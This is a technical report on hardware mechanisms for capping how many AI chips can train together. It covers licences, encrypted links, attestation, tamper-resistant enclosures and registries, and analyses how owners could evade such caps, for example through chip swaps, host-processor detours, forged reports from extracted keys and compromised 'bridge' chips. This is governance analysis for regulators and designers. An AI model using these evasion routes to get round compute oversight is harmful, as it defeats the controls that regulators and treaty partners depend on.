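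An owner can ignore a rule change until the current licence runs out, so three-month licences allow a delay of up to three months, as Petrie and Aarne note. The delay can be longer if licences are measured in clock cycles, because the count stops while a chip is off or idle, and an owner could leave some chips unused to save their allowance. A secure clock would fix this but needs its own reliable power. Petrie and Aarne also suggest usage reports to detect saved allowances.

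Very short licences burden operators, and a network failure could stop legitimate work. Petrie recommends that licences last for days, which leaves time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. Petrie and Aarne propose delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, so that nothing secret can leak out. A data diode is enough for licences with serial numbers, but not for licences with nonces, because a nonce has to leave the building before the licence can come in.

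### When a licence lapses during a job

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip halts when its allowance reaches zero. One halted chip can stop an entire training job. The chips in a set won't all run out at once, so the first to run out determines the deadline for the rest.

Careful owners would rarely reach that point. In the 2024 design, a chip can store several licences and load the next one automatically. In the 2025 design, each licence adds to the remaining allowance, so the owner can renew early. The issuer would have to limit how much allowance a chip can accumulate. When a set's list changes, a chip would also have to discard any allowance left over from the old list, because otherwise it could keep using the old members after the issuer had separated them.

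An adjustable set could treat every partner as an outsider until the new licence arrives, instead of halting the chips. In the sample licence, a chip's traffic to its partners would drop from 450 GB/s in each direction to 7.8 MB/s. Communication that normally takes one second would take 16 hours, and the training job would effectively stop. But each chip could still do work that fits on it alone.

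The job need not lose much progress. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume training. A checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 TB for a model with 100 billion parameters. If the storage is outside the set, saving this at 1 GB/s takes about 23 minutes. A grace period of half an hour after expiry would allow one last checkpoint without giving the owner much extra training.

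Another option is to slow the chip itself. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an NVIDIA A100 with adjustable limits on its internal memory. Cutting the capacity of one shared memory to an eighth reduced prompt-processing speed by 80%. Making the same memory respond eight times more slowly had a similar effect on the speed of generating answers. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The mechanism is cheap and less drastic than a halt, but it slows small jobs as well as large ones, which an adjustable set is supposed to avoid.

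Petrie and Aarne consider a guaranteed minimum that no later update could take away. The issuer loses most of its control if the minimum is too high, and the owner gains almost nothing if it is too low. The issuer also couldn't repair a security flaw in the guaranteed version without the owner's cooperation. For an adjustable set, a reasonable minimum might be one server of eight chips with a permanent list, which would be a small fixed set inside the adjustable one.

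### Moving chips between sets

Frequent renewal creates a risk that a fixed set doesn't have. A chip that moves to another set can keep the data in its memory, so an owner could move chips between sets to get data past the limit on outside bandwidth.

Suppose an owner has eight sets of 128 H100s, each training its own copy of one model on different text, and the issuer allows a new arrangement every day. On the first day, the owner swaps half the chips in each set for half the chips in another. Each new set contains two copies of the model and can average them at full speed. A second swap combines four copies, and a third combines all eight. The owner has merged the work of 1,024 chips in three days, although no licence covered more than 128.

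The tighter the limit on outside bandwidth, the more an owner gains by moving chips between sets to carry data. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 64 of them can carry 5.1 TB. At 1 GB/s, the outside link moves that much in 85 minutes, so exchanging the chips daily would add only about 6% to the link's daily capacity. At 1 Mb/s, the link would need about 470 days. Carrying disks between sets would have the same effect, so the limit would have to cover storage as well.

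Serial numbers also stop an owner who holds valid licences for two sets from switching a chip back and forth between them. A chip that has accepted licence 38 can't return to licence 37, so every move requires a new licence from the issuer.

The issuer could also require a chip to erase its memory before it joins a new set. Petrie and Aarne include a similar step in a method for counting the operations that go into a model, in which each chip starts by switching off long enough to lose its data. Erasure does little good if the owner can quickly reload the checkpoint. Loading 1.4 TB takes 23 minutes at 1 GB/s and about 130 days at 1 Mb/s. But a 1 Mb/s limit would also make an honest buyer wait more than two weeks to load a finished 200 GB model.

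Limiting the number of moves would be simpler. A set of 128 chips needs roughly one replacement a month at most, so an allowance of two a month would usually cover repairs. At that rate, exchanging 64 chips would take 32 months. Two H100s can carry 160 GB of data, about half of what even a 1 Mb/s link can transmit in a month.

A limit on moves doesn't stop an owner from doing a large training run in instalments. If the issuer occasionally approves a set of 1,024 chips for a week, the owner can save a checkpoint at the end and continue from it the next time. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar trick against a limit on total computation, in which a developer presents successive parts of one run as unrelated projects. To counter this, they suggest delaying data that comes in from outside. They estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months if chips halted after 10^26 operations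 and a checkpoint then had to wait three months before re-entering.

The delay would have to apply to all large files, because encrypted checkpoints look like any other data. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of data without delay, keep a running total, and exempt data that an auditor had inspected. Without an inspection, a buyer would have to wait three months to load a newly released model.

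## Which component would enforce the limit?

A component can limit only the traffic that passes through it, and only while the owner leaves it in place. Cluster-management software has the most information about a cluster, but the owner can delete it. The owner can't remove the AI chips and still train a large model, but each chip detects little beyond its own links. The table compares five places where a manufacturer or regulator could put the limit.

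| Component | What it can detect | What someone would have to build | Chips already sold? | Traffic that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Its own links and its partners' identities | Circuits that encrypt and count all traffic | No, except for weaker firmware versions | None, if the rule covers every port |
| Network card | Data passing between its chips and other racks | A card with a protected processor | Yes, with a replacement card | Links inside the rack, and other cards |
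| Switch | Devices plugged into it and the traffic between them | A switch that checks identities and caps traffic | Yes, with a replacement switch | Direct cables, and ordinary switches |
| Management software | The whole cluster, as the devices report it | Mostly changes to existing programs | Yes | Anything the owner runs without it |
| Limited cabling | Nothing about the chips (inspectors check the cables) | Slow links, cameras and an inspection system | Yes | Hidden cables and radio links |

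### Management software and switches

O'Gara and colleagues think management software may be the easiest choice if the cluster's owner is cooperative, because existing programs already report much of a cluster's configuration. They list three from NVIDIA: NCCL, which moves data between GPUs; UFM, which manages the network; and DCGM, which monitors the cluster. But they doubt that a regulator could make such software both mandatory and hard to bypass. Data centres also mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication software for the H800, so a limit inside NCCL might not have constrained them.

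Software is more useful when the chips' owner is trustworthy but the user may not be, as when a cloud company rents parts of a cluster to customers who have no physical access to the machines. NVIDIA's DOCA software can isolate customers' networks from one another in Rubin racks, according to TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. A cloud company could use this kind of isolation to keep each customer within a set, but it would not restrain a company that buys chips and runs them itself.

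Software that enforces the limit against an unwilling owner would take much longer to develop. Scher and Thiergart consider chips that run only approved functions, with a rule such as no training across more than 16 GPUs. They rate the feasibility as medium and expect development to take two to five years, mainly because the restriction has to withstand deliberate attack. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that attestation can help prove which software a chip ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else.

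A switch carries traffic for many chips, so one at the edge of a set could count all the traffic leaving the set. But it has information only about the devices plugged directly into it, so it cannot be used to determine how far the cluster extends beyond them. Switches can already take part in attestation. For example, NVIDIA includes the four NVLink switches of an eight-GPU H100 or H200 server in the configuration that a customer can check.

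An owner can get around a limit built into a network switch by swapping in an ordinary switch or by running cables directly from chip to chip, as Google does in its TPU grids. A restricted switch would only constrain the owner if the chips could not work without it, which would again require a rule on the chip. Network switches also carry traffic for other kinds of work, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to restrict AI training without disrupting that work.

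### Encrypted links

The strictest rule on the chip itself is to encrypt all data leaving it and give the keys only to members of the set, so that whoever controls the keys determines how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest this approach partly because no single device needs a map of the cluster.

Petrie and Aarne describe how a group of devices could set up such links:

1. Each device gets the public keys of its approved partners, either from the issuer or from a stored table.
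2. It generates a random session key, a temporary secret that encrypts its own outgoing data.
3. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each partner's public key and sends out the copies. Each partner can open only its own.
4. The partners check that they may communicate with the sender, then load its session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

In a set of 128 chips, each chip would create one session key and send a copy to each of the other 127. One key per sender is convenient because chips often send the same data to many partners. But all 127 partners would hold the same key, so a compromised partner could read everything the sender transmits or forge messages in its name. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a summary of recent traffic, which would expose forgeries.

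The encryption itself can be very fast. With a common method called AES-GCM, the sender uses the session key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the data. The receiver generates the same stream to recover the data. Because the stream does not depend on the data, the sender can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay. The sender also attaches a short tag that lets the receiver detect any change to the message. The sender must never repeat a counter value under the same key, because an attacker could exploit even one repetition.

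Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. At that rate, the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic would use about 3% of the chip's computing power, and its 128 GB/s of PCIe traffic would use about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead.

Encryption controls who can read the data, but not how much data leaves. A set still has to exchange prompts, answers and model files with the outside, so the chip also needs a capped channel for data that non-members can read. Some switches add up gradients in transit, which they can't do with encrypted data, so they would need keys and would have to be trusted members of the set.

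### What current chips encrypt

NVIDIA has added much of the necessary hardware since the H100. The H100 encrypts PCIe traffic between a single GPU and its host processor, the CPU that runs the server. When NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to servers with eight H100s or H200s, it left NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance.

The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits for NVLink that work at close to full speed, according to *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The thread also shows that customers had to wait for a driver update before they could use the circuits. NVIDIA says its HGX B200 and B300 systems can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs, and that inference with confidential computing reaches up to 98% of its normal speed. Blackwell racks with 72 GPUs use NVIDIA's Grace host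 processor, which does not support confidential computing.

Rubin removes that obstacle with a new host processor, Vera. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and the links between them. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts every internal connection.

These features protect customers from other people, and the customer decides whether to use them. VentureBeat presents them as a way for companies to check a cloud provider's security cryptographically instead of relying on a contract. Limiting communication to a set of chips would require encryption that the owner cannot turn off, and keys that never reach chips outside the set. New firmware might impose this on some Blackwell and Rubin chips already in use, but only NVIDIA could sign it, and an owner could decline to install it.

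Any rule that needs new circuits will take much longer to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chipmakers start work.

### Random checks instead of full encryption

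Chips that cannot encrypt all their traffic could repeat the identity check at random times. But an owner could insert a device that forwards each challenge to the real chip and sends data from another source the rest of the time.

Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger version that checks the data itself. Two devices share a secret key and a random seed, a number that both use to compute the same unpredictable sequence. The sequence selects a small fraction of the data blocks. The sender attaches a genuine tag to each selected block and a meaningless tag to every other block, so that an outsider cannot tell which blocks were selected. The receiver checks a random portion of the genuine tags.

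If the receiver checks one block in 1,000, someone who replaces 1,000 blocks has a 37% chance of escaping notice, and someone who replaces 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. The receiver would therefore quickly detect steady smuggling of gradients into a set. But anyone who taps the cable can still read the data going out. The encryption circuits would also have to run all the time, because an attacker might otherwise learn from their activity which tags are genuine. Petrie and Aarne warn that partial checking makes the security of the whole system much harder to reason about.

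### A guarantee processor in the network card

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would enforce the limit with a small processor separate from the AI chip. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) place this processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can block or encrypt the data passing through. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. They prefer a separate processor because outsiders can audit it more easily than a chipmaker's secret design, and because one design could serve several kinds of AI chip. A team was already building a prototype from standard parts for less than $5,000 per unit, though without all the security of the full design.

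Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest enforcing the limit with a "guarantee processor" built into the network card. Modern cards already have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can read an AI chip's memory directly. The card would also handle less data than a processor closer to the chip's core. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its memory and 900 GB/s with other GPUs over NVLink, but only 128 GB/s over the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network.

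Network cards are also fairly easy to replace, which makes the design attractive for chips already sold. Amazon puts its own cards in its NVIDIA racks, and its Nitro system uses network cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart. But large cloud companies have their own network protocols and encryption hardware, and Petrie and Aarne expect switching to a FlexHEG version would be costly.

An owner can also replace the card to escape the limit. Petrie and colleagues mention a remedy for separate processors in general: pairing the AI chip cryptographically with one particular processor so that the chip cannot run without it. This pairing would have to be designed into the chip. For chips already sold, the enclosure would have to prevent the swap, so the limit would be only as strong as the enclosure.

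A rule in the network card also does not cover NVLink traffic. This is harmless if every chip on the same NVLink network belongs to the same set, as in a Rubin rack sold as one unit. Network cards other than the main ones are a bigger problem. A Rubin rack has 18 trays of four GPUs. Besides its main cards, each tray has a BlueField-4, an 800 Gb/s network processor for infrastructure and security work. Together, the 18 BlueFields can carry 1.8 TB/s in each direction. If the rule covered only the main cards, the owner could still send 200 GB of gradients out of the rack in about 0.11 seconds.

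### Network equipment, inspectors and cameras

Scher and Thiergart's retrofit leaves the AI chips unchanged and relies on network equipment that can be switched between a slow and a fast setting. Inspectors would visit at random to check the wiring and the position of the switch, without seeing the operator's code, models or training data. Cameras would monitor the site between visits.

They would also have to look for hidden connections. A wireless link at 500 Mb/s, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, might be enough for a set to join a distributed training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest surrounding each set with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Someone would have to monitor the supply of approved equipment, in case an operator obtained cables that were secretly faster than the limit allowed.

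The slow setting would make it impractical to load a large model, so Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast one occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, a 200 GB model takes four seconds to load. If the fast setting stayed on for an hour, the link could carry 180 TB in each direction, more than enough to exchange the results of two days' training. The inspectors would need to control how long the fast setting stays on and probably which way the data flows.

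In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this retrofit as high and estimated that it would take one to two years to develop. They rated both a fixed set built into the chips and FlexHEG as medium, and estimated three to five years for the fixed set and two to five for FlexHEG. These are rough estimates of how long development would take if someone started it. In April 2026, Ansari ranked the options similarly. He graded external limits on cluster size as "near-term", which means that they need engineering but no fundamental research, and he graded limits on the chip two grades lower.

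The retrofit requires access to buildings, which two governments could grant each other in a treaty. A country that exports chips usually can't send inspectors to an uncooperative buyer, so export controls would need a limit that ships with the chip.

### The route through the host processor

The host processor sends the AI chips instructions and data, usually over PCIe. A limit that covers only NVLink and the main network cards would leave this route open. A chip could copy its gradients into the host's memory, and the host could send them through an ordinary network card to a second host, which would pass them to a chip in another set.

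O'Gara and colleagues expect this detour to reduce performance, but the loss depends on which link the detour replaces. An H100 can send 450 GB/s over NVLink and about 64 GB/s over PCIe, so traffic that normally uses NVLink would take about seven times as long, which would badly slow tensor parallelism. But traffic between servers normally goes through a network card, at 50 GB/s per GPU in a cluster like DeepSeek's, and PCIe is at least that fast.

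If the owner of a set of 128 H100s in 16 servers added one unrestricted 400 Gb/s card to each server, the 16 cards could together send 800 GB/s out of the set. The 200 GB of gradients from a model with 100 billion parameters would leave in a quarter of a second, compared with more than three minutes at 1 GB/s. A limit that didn't cover the host would therefore barely restrict data parallelism.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a longer delay on PCIe connections might deter this, but it would probably hurt the wrong users. Data parallelism can send gradients in a few large transfers, so an extra millisecond at the start of each would hardly matter. With the same delay, a program that exchanges 100 short messages with the host for every token could generate at most ten tokens per second.

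A cap on PCIe bandwidth would stop the gradients, but it would also slow everything else that passes between chip and host. Filling an H100's 80 GB of memory takes little more than a second at full speed, but would take almost three hours at 7.8 MB/s, the chip's share of a 1 GB/s limit. Rubin connects chip and host through a version of NVLink that carries 1.8 TB/s, so a cap on PCIe would not cover that connection. Capping the NVLink connection as well would disable one of Rubin's main features, which is that programs can treat the memories of chip and host as a single pool.

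It seems better to make the host a member of the set, as in the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, and limit its connections outside the set. Chips and hosts could then exchange data at full speed, and only data leaving the host would count towards the limit. The host would need a protected identity and firmware that the owner cannot replace. Vera has some of the necessary features, as do the Intel and AMD processors that NVIDIA requires for confidential computing on eight H100s.

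The limit would have to cover every port through which the host can send data, including those for storage, management and any network cards the owner adds later. Work that fits inside the set would run normally. Reading training data from outside storage would be slower, as would large jobs that span several sets, such as weather simulations.

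## How would an outsider check a set, and what could tampering achieve?

A regulator or treaty partner outside the data centre can't observe whether a limit works, even if it covers every port. They have to rely on the chips' signed reports, records of who owns the chips, and visits. O'Gara and colleagues list how to attest a fixed set remotely and how to detect tampering with it as unsolved problems.

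### One attestation of a whole set

Suppose an outsider, the verifier, wants to check a set of 128 H100s. No current product does this for a whole set, but the check might run as follows:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the owner, who passes it to all 128 chips.
2. Each chip's root of trust writes a report. It contains the nonce, the chip's identity and firmware version, a hash of its whitelist, its limit on outside bandwidth, and the identities of the partners with which it has communicated.
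3. The chip signs the report with its private key and attaches a certificate, in which the manufacturer confirms that the matching public key belongs to a real chip.
4. The verifier checks every certificate and signature, rejects any report with an old nonce, and compares the firmware with the approved version.
5. The verifier compares the 128 reports with one another.

The data is small. Hashes of 127 partners take about 4 KB, so the whole set's reports and certificates come to roughly 1 MB.

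The comparison in the last step catches errors that no single report would reveal. All 128 whitelist hashes should be the same. If chip 5's report lists chip 9 as a partner, chip 9's report should also list chip 5. Every listed partner should have a report, so if chip 40's report lists a partner that has none, the owner has left out that partner's report. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting, and they want verifiable cluster configurations partly to prevent it.

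The challenge passes through the owner's hands, so the owner could unplug some cables before forwarding it. To reveal this, each chip should list every partner it has had since the previous challenge, not just its current ones. This record has to survive a loss of power, as the serial numbers of licences do.

An owner could also decline to report. With an adjustable set, the issuer can withhold the next licence until the reports arrive. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar arrangement, in which new licences depend on evidence of compliance. A fixed set needs no further licences, so a law or contract would have to penalise owners who don't report.

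### Genuine, obedient and complete

A successful check is meant to support three claims. The first, genuineness, is that each chip is the manufacturer's product. The second, obedience, is that each chip communicates at high bandwidth only with chips on its whitelist and keeps to its outside limit. The third, completeness, is that no other chip has a fast link to the set.

The certificate and signature establish genuineness, provided that the manufacturer certifies only real chips and that each private key stays inside its chip.

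The verifier has to infer whether a chip enforces the whitelist by comparing the firmware identified in the chip's report with a version that experts have examined and found to enforce it. If that version has a flaw, an owner might exploit it while the chip still sends accurate reports. If dedicated circuits enforced the whitelist instead of firmware, the verifier would only need to know that the chip is a genuine example of the right model, although circuits can have flaws too.

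Completeness is the hardest to establish because a hidden chip signs nothing, so the verifier has to reason from the chips that did report. If every member of the set blocks connections from outside chips, no outside chip can join. But this argument fails if even one member doesn't block them. If the verifier is 99.9% confident in each chip and the chips' faults are independent, the probability that all 128 members block outside chips is 88%. For a company with 10,000 chips, the probability that they all do is about 1 in 22,000.

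Reports from one set also do not cover chips that the owner keeps elsewhere. A chip registry, which records each chip's identity and owner, would help. If the registry lists 10,000 chips for a company, they should fill 78 sets of 128, with the remaining 16 in a 79th. Each identity should appear in exactly one set, and the owner has to account for any that do not appear.

Some of the missing chips will be broken, and a broken chip can't sign a statement to confirm its failure. If one GPU fault in four is permanent, as in the earlier estimate from the Llama 3 record, about 250 of every 10,000 chips would fail permanently each year. An owner could hide two whole sets of working chips by reporting them among these failures. The registry would therefore need proof, such as the return of every dead chip.

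CNAS also concludes that on-chip governance mechanisms need ownership tracking and some form of inspection. Manufacturers already collect some of the data. For example, the terms for the research version of NVIDIA's attestation service allow the company to collect a customer's IP address and information that identifies the GPU. These data cover only chips whose owners use the service, and an IP address is weak evidence of location. A registry would also miss chips sold before it began and chips from manufacturers that don't take part.

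Inspectors can look for devices that don't sign anything. They can count chips, compare serial numbers with the registry, trace cables and look for damage. They can also find an unregistered chip that a dishonest member has connected to its set, even if the chip might not appear in the other members' reports.

### What current chips can attest

The closest existing equivalent covers a single server with eight H100s and four NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a complete run. A program generates a nonce, collects signed evidence from all eight GPUs and checks it, then does the same for the four switches with a new nonce. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, which covers the same program, also describes a final check that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. If all the checks succeed, the program marks the GPUs as ready for use.

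This is a small version of what a set would need, but users start the program to protect their own work. It first counts the GPUs and switches in the server. It does not check whether the server's network cards connect those eight GPUs to thousands of others.

A user can have the evidence checked on the server or send it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA made generally available for the H100 in July 2023. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA, the service fetches reference measurements, which are the values that authentic firmware should produce, and compares them with the GPU's report. It also checks the signatures and whether the certificates are still valid, then returns a signed result. Intel's attestation service accepts up to eight NVIDIA GPUs per request, so a set of 128 would take 16 requests, and the verifier would have to compare the results.

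The larger gap is in what the reports contain. The latest version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items for each GPU, including the hardware model, a unique identity, the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matches, the state of the certificates, and whether debugging functions are switched off. One optional item identifies the GPU's connections to NVLink switches. The list has no entry for a whitelist, a limit on outside bandwidth, or the network cards and distant GPUs that the chip has exchanged data with.

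Other components have attestation too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the NVLink 6 switch, the BlueField-3 network processor, and three generations of network cards up to the ConnectX-9. For a tray of NVLink switches, NVIDIA lists items such as the switch and management controller firmware. This information would help a verifier decide whether to trust a switch, but not determine what is plugged into it.

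Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, provides a signed record of a chip's identity and firmware. Outsiders can study the design, which would matter in a treaty between rivals who don't trust each other's chipmakers. But Caliptra doesn't enforce a whitelist or count the traffic on a chip's links. The chip's designer would have to add those functions and make sure the signed record covers them.

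So today's attestation addresses genuineness well. It addresses obedience only in part, because it identifies the firmware but no current firmware enforces a set, and it barely addresses completeness. Adding a few fields to a report would be fairly easy. Combining attestations from many kinds of device into a system that reliably counts the chips in a cluster would be harder, and O'Gara and colleagues leave that problem open.

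### Keys the owner cannot read

A signature shows which key signed a report, and the verifier assumes that the key is still inside the chip. If the owner has extracted the key, an ordinary computer can sign a report that contains the verifier's fresh nonce and any firmware version and list of partners the owner chooses. The real chip could be running different firmware in another building.

A report forged with one chip's stolen key would still have to agree with the genuine reports from the other 127 chips in the set. Cross-checking therefore limits the damage from a single stolen key. It offers little protection if the same weakness exposes every chip, because an owner with all 128 keys could forge matching reports for an entire set that does not exist.

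Each chip in a set needs a private key to prove its identity to its partners and to the verifier, and an attacker could try to extract that key. A simple off-switch can avoid this risk, because a chip that only checks licences needs just the issuer's public key. Petrie's main off-switch design therefore stores no secret for an attacker to extract.

Current products do not protect these keys well enough for this purpose. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), the protected computing environments that such attestation relies on are not secure against physical attacks and depend on an honest manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

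One possible improvement is to make the key depend on the enclosure around the chip. Manufacturing leaves tiny, random variations in every enclosure. The device measures these each time it starts and computes its key from them, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key or sign reports. This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that the computation may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. They suggest adding sensors that monitor the enclosure while the chip is running, and having each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal so that someone investigates if the signal stops.

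### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but it does not stop the attacker. Tamper-responsive hardware detects an intrusion and reacts, for example by deleting its keys or permanently disabling the chip. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the term "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat.

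Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody inspects the hardware. CNAS therefore proposes it as an early step for places that allow occasional inspections. Its later goal is tamper-proof chips, which would make inspections less necessary. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard even in the long run. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

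Nuclear monitoring already uses seals and round-the-clock cameras, and data centres typically have such cameras too. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these methods to AI chips would take two to ten person-years, and that data centres could have the adapted methods within one to three years.

Tamper-proof hardware is much further away. The strictest widely used standard for protecting cryptographic devices is level 4 of the US government's FIPS 140. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating in April 2025, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate what this would cost per device.

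AI chips make the problem harder because they run hot. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure has to release the heat while keeping tools out. False alarms matter too, especially if the response to an alarm destroys the chip. If each chip had one false alarm per century, a company with 10,000 chips would have 100 a year. Losing those chips would increase the estimated 250 permanent failures a year by 40%.

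The protection a set needs depends on the attacker. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, distinguishes three contexts by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. The examples and protections in the table illustrate how these contexts might apply to sets.

| Context | Attackers | Example | Protection for a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spend little and are very averse to discovery | A cloud company that wants to keep its good name | Current attestation with added reports on partners, plus a registry |
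| Covertly adversarial | Will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery | A country that secretly breaks a treaty | Tamper-evident hardware and random inspections |
| Openly adversarial | Will spend very large sums and do not mind discovery | A country that has abandoned a treaty, or a buyer of smuggled chips beyond the seller's reach | Tamper-responsive or tamper-proof hardware |

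The boundaries are not obvious in practice. Petrie and Aarne treat even AI companies under domestic regulation as covert adversaries. They expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees in any cheating because of the risk of whistleblowers. But they point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to cheat emissions tests.

A country could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort, or thousands to an open one. The country might also help design the hardware under a treaty and secretly weaken it in advance. The other parties would then want to examine the design themselves and take apart randomly selected chips.

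The same chip could also move between contexts during its life. A country might comply for three years, then leave the treaty and have its engineers tamper with the chips it already has. Seals that deterred secret tampering would no longer restrain the country, so a limit meant to outlast the treaty needs hardware that can respond to an attack by itself.

### Bridge chips

A bridge chip is a compromised chip that carries data between its own set and other sets. It remains on the whitelist, so its partners accept it as usual, but it ignores the limit on outside bandwidth.

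Data parallelism suits this attack well. The members of each set can combine their gradients over their own fast links, so only the total has to leave the set. The bridge sends out its set's total, receives the combined result from the other sets, and passes it to its partners, which can follow their rules throughout.

In principle, compromising one chip per set is enough to bridge the sets. A company with 10,000 chips in 79 sets would need to compromise about 79 chips, or 0.8% of its stock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this could make a limit on connections much easier to defeat than mechanisms that require compromising every device.

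Petrie's off-switch paper considers a secret project with $1 billion and aims to prevent unauthorised use of at least 10,000 chips. By a rough calculation, if the attacker has to compromise all 10,000, a cost of $100,000 per chip would use up the whole budget. If there are only 79 bridges to compromise, each one would have to cost the attacker about $12.7 million to do the same. Much of the expense may be in learning how to compromise the first bridge, after which the other 78 could be far cheaper.

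The bridges would slow training, but perhaps not by enough. A single 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB/s in each direction. In a run like Llama 3 405B's, each set would have to send about 131 GB/s of gradients to keep up with its chips. If the chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, each training step would take about 2.6 times as long as usual. If the bridges combined the gradients in a ring, each would send nearly twice as much data, and a step would take about 5.2 times as long as usual.

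At those speeds, the 10,000 chips would do the work of roughly 3,800 or 1,900 unrestricted ones, both far more than the 128 the limit was supposed to allow. An attacker could also restore full speed by increasing the number of bridges to three per set in the more favourable case, or six with the ring. Six bridges in each of the 79 sets would be 474 chips, still less than 5% of the total.

These estimates assume that a bridge can collect gradients from its own set as fast as it sends them out. In a Rubin rack, NVLink is easily fast enough. In a set of H100 servers, most members reach the bridge through network cards, so internal traffic could compete with traffic to the other sets and slow the run further.

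Linking smaller sets would take more bridges. With 64 chips per set, the company would have 157 sets and need at least 157 compromised chips. But smaller sets also restrict honest buyers more.

### Making bridges slower or easier to find

A bridge can ignore its own limit, so another component has to enforce any useful cap on its traffic. Suppose the network cards allow each chip to send at most 10 Gb/s (1.25 GB/s) out of the set. Moving 131 GB/s would then take 105 bridges in every set of 128, and the attacker would again have to compromise most of the 10,000 chips.

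The attacker might tamper with the network cards instead, so those would need comparable protection. The cards would also have to distinguish traffic entering or leaving the set from traffic between its members. This is easiest when a whole rack is one set, because all traffic through its main network cards is entering or leaving the set. In a set of H100 servers, the same cards also carry traffic between members, so a simple cap of 10 Gb/s would slow legitimate work.

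Cross-checking reports can miss communication between two bridges in different sets. If each leaves the other out of its report, the verifier will find no mismatch. But a bridge might still stand out if the honest members count how much data they exchange with each partner, because gradients from the whole set pass through it.

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent measurements, such as network traffic, performance counters and power use, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. Sets that train one model together have to wait for one another. In the Llama 3 example, with one bridge per set, they would exchange gradients about every 16 seconds. A company that had declared 79 unrelated jobs might struggle to explain why activity in all 79 sets rose and fell together. But O'Gara and colleagues point out that owners can disguise a workload by adding irrelevant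 computation, so such patterns would be better used as a reason for an inspection than as proof.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips for tampering. If all 10,000 chips had been altered, examining one would be enough. If 79 had been altered, a sample of 100 would have a 55% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 371 would have a 95% chance. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they examine it.

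Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently break some older seals, but think it would be hard to hide doing so across a large fraction of a data centre's chips. This is much less reassuring for a bridge attack, which involves only a small fraction of the chips. They also note that an owner could keep a few altered chips away from inspectors by reporting them as "lost". Reports from unaltered partner chips could expose this lie if they showed that a "lost" chip was still exchanging data with them.

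Inspecting the cables may be simpler. A set that may exchange only 1 GB/s with the outside needs no more than a 10 Gb/s connection, so a 400 Gb/s cable leading out of it would be suspicious whatever the chips report. An owner could remove such cables before an announced visit, but 79 sets that depended on them would have to stop sharing gradients each time. Random visits and cameras would make hiding the cables harder. A chip exporter whose customer refuses inspections can't use any of these methods and has to rely on the network cards' limits and the cost of compromising the bridges.

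## How large a set, and how little bandwidth outside it?

A limit on bandwidth outside a set must be well below the rate at which sets exchange gradients when training a model together, but above the rate at which they exchange text with users. Scher and Thiergart estimated both rates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's 16,384 H100s correspond to 128 sets of 128 chips, and each set has its own copy of the model. Once per step, each set sends its gradients to a central server and receives the average over all sets. The table shows the rest of the estimate.

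| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
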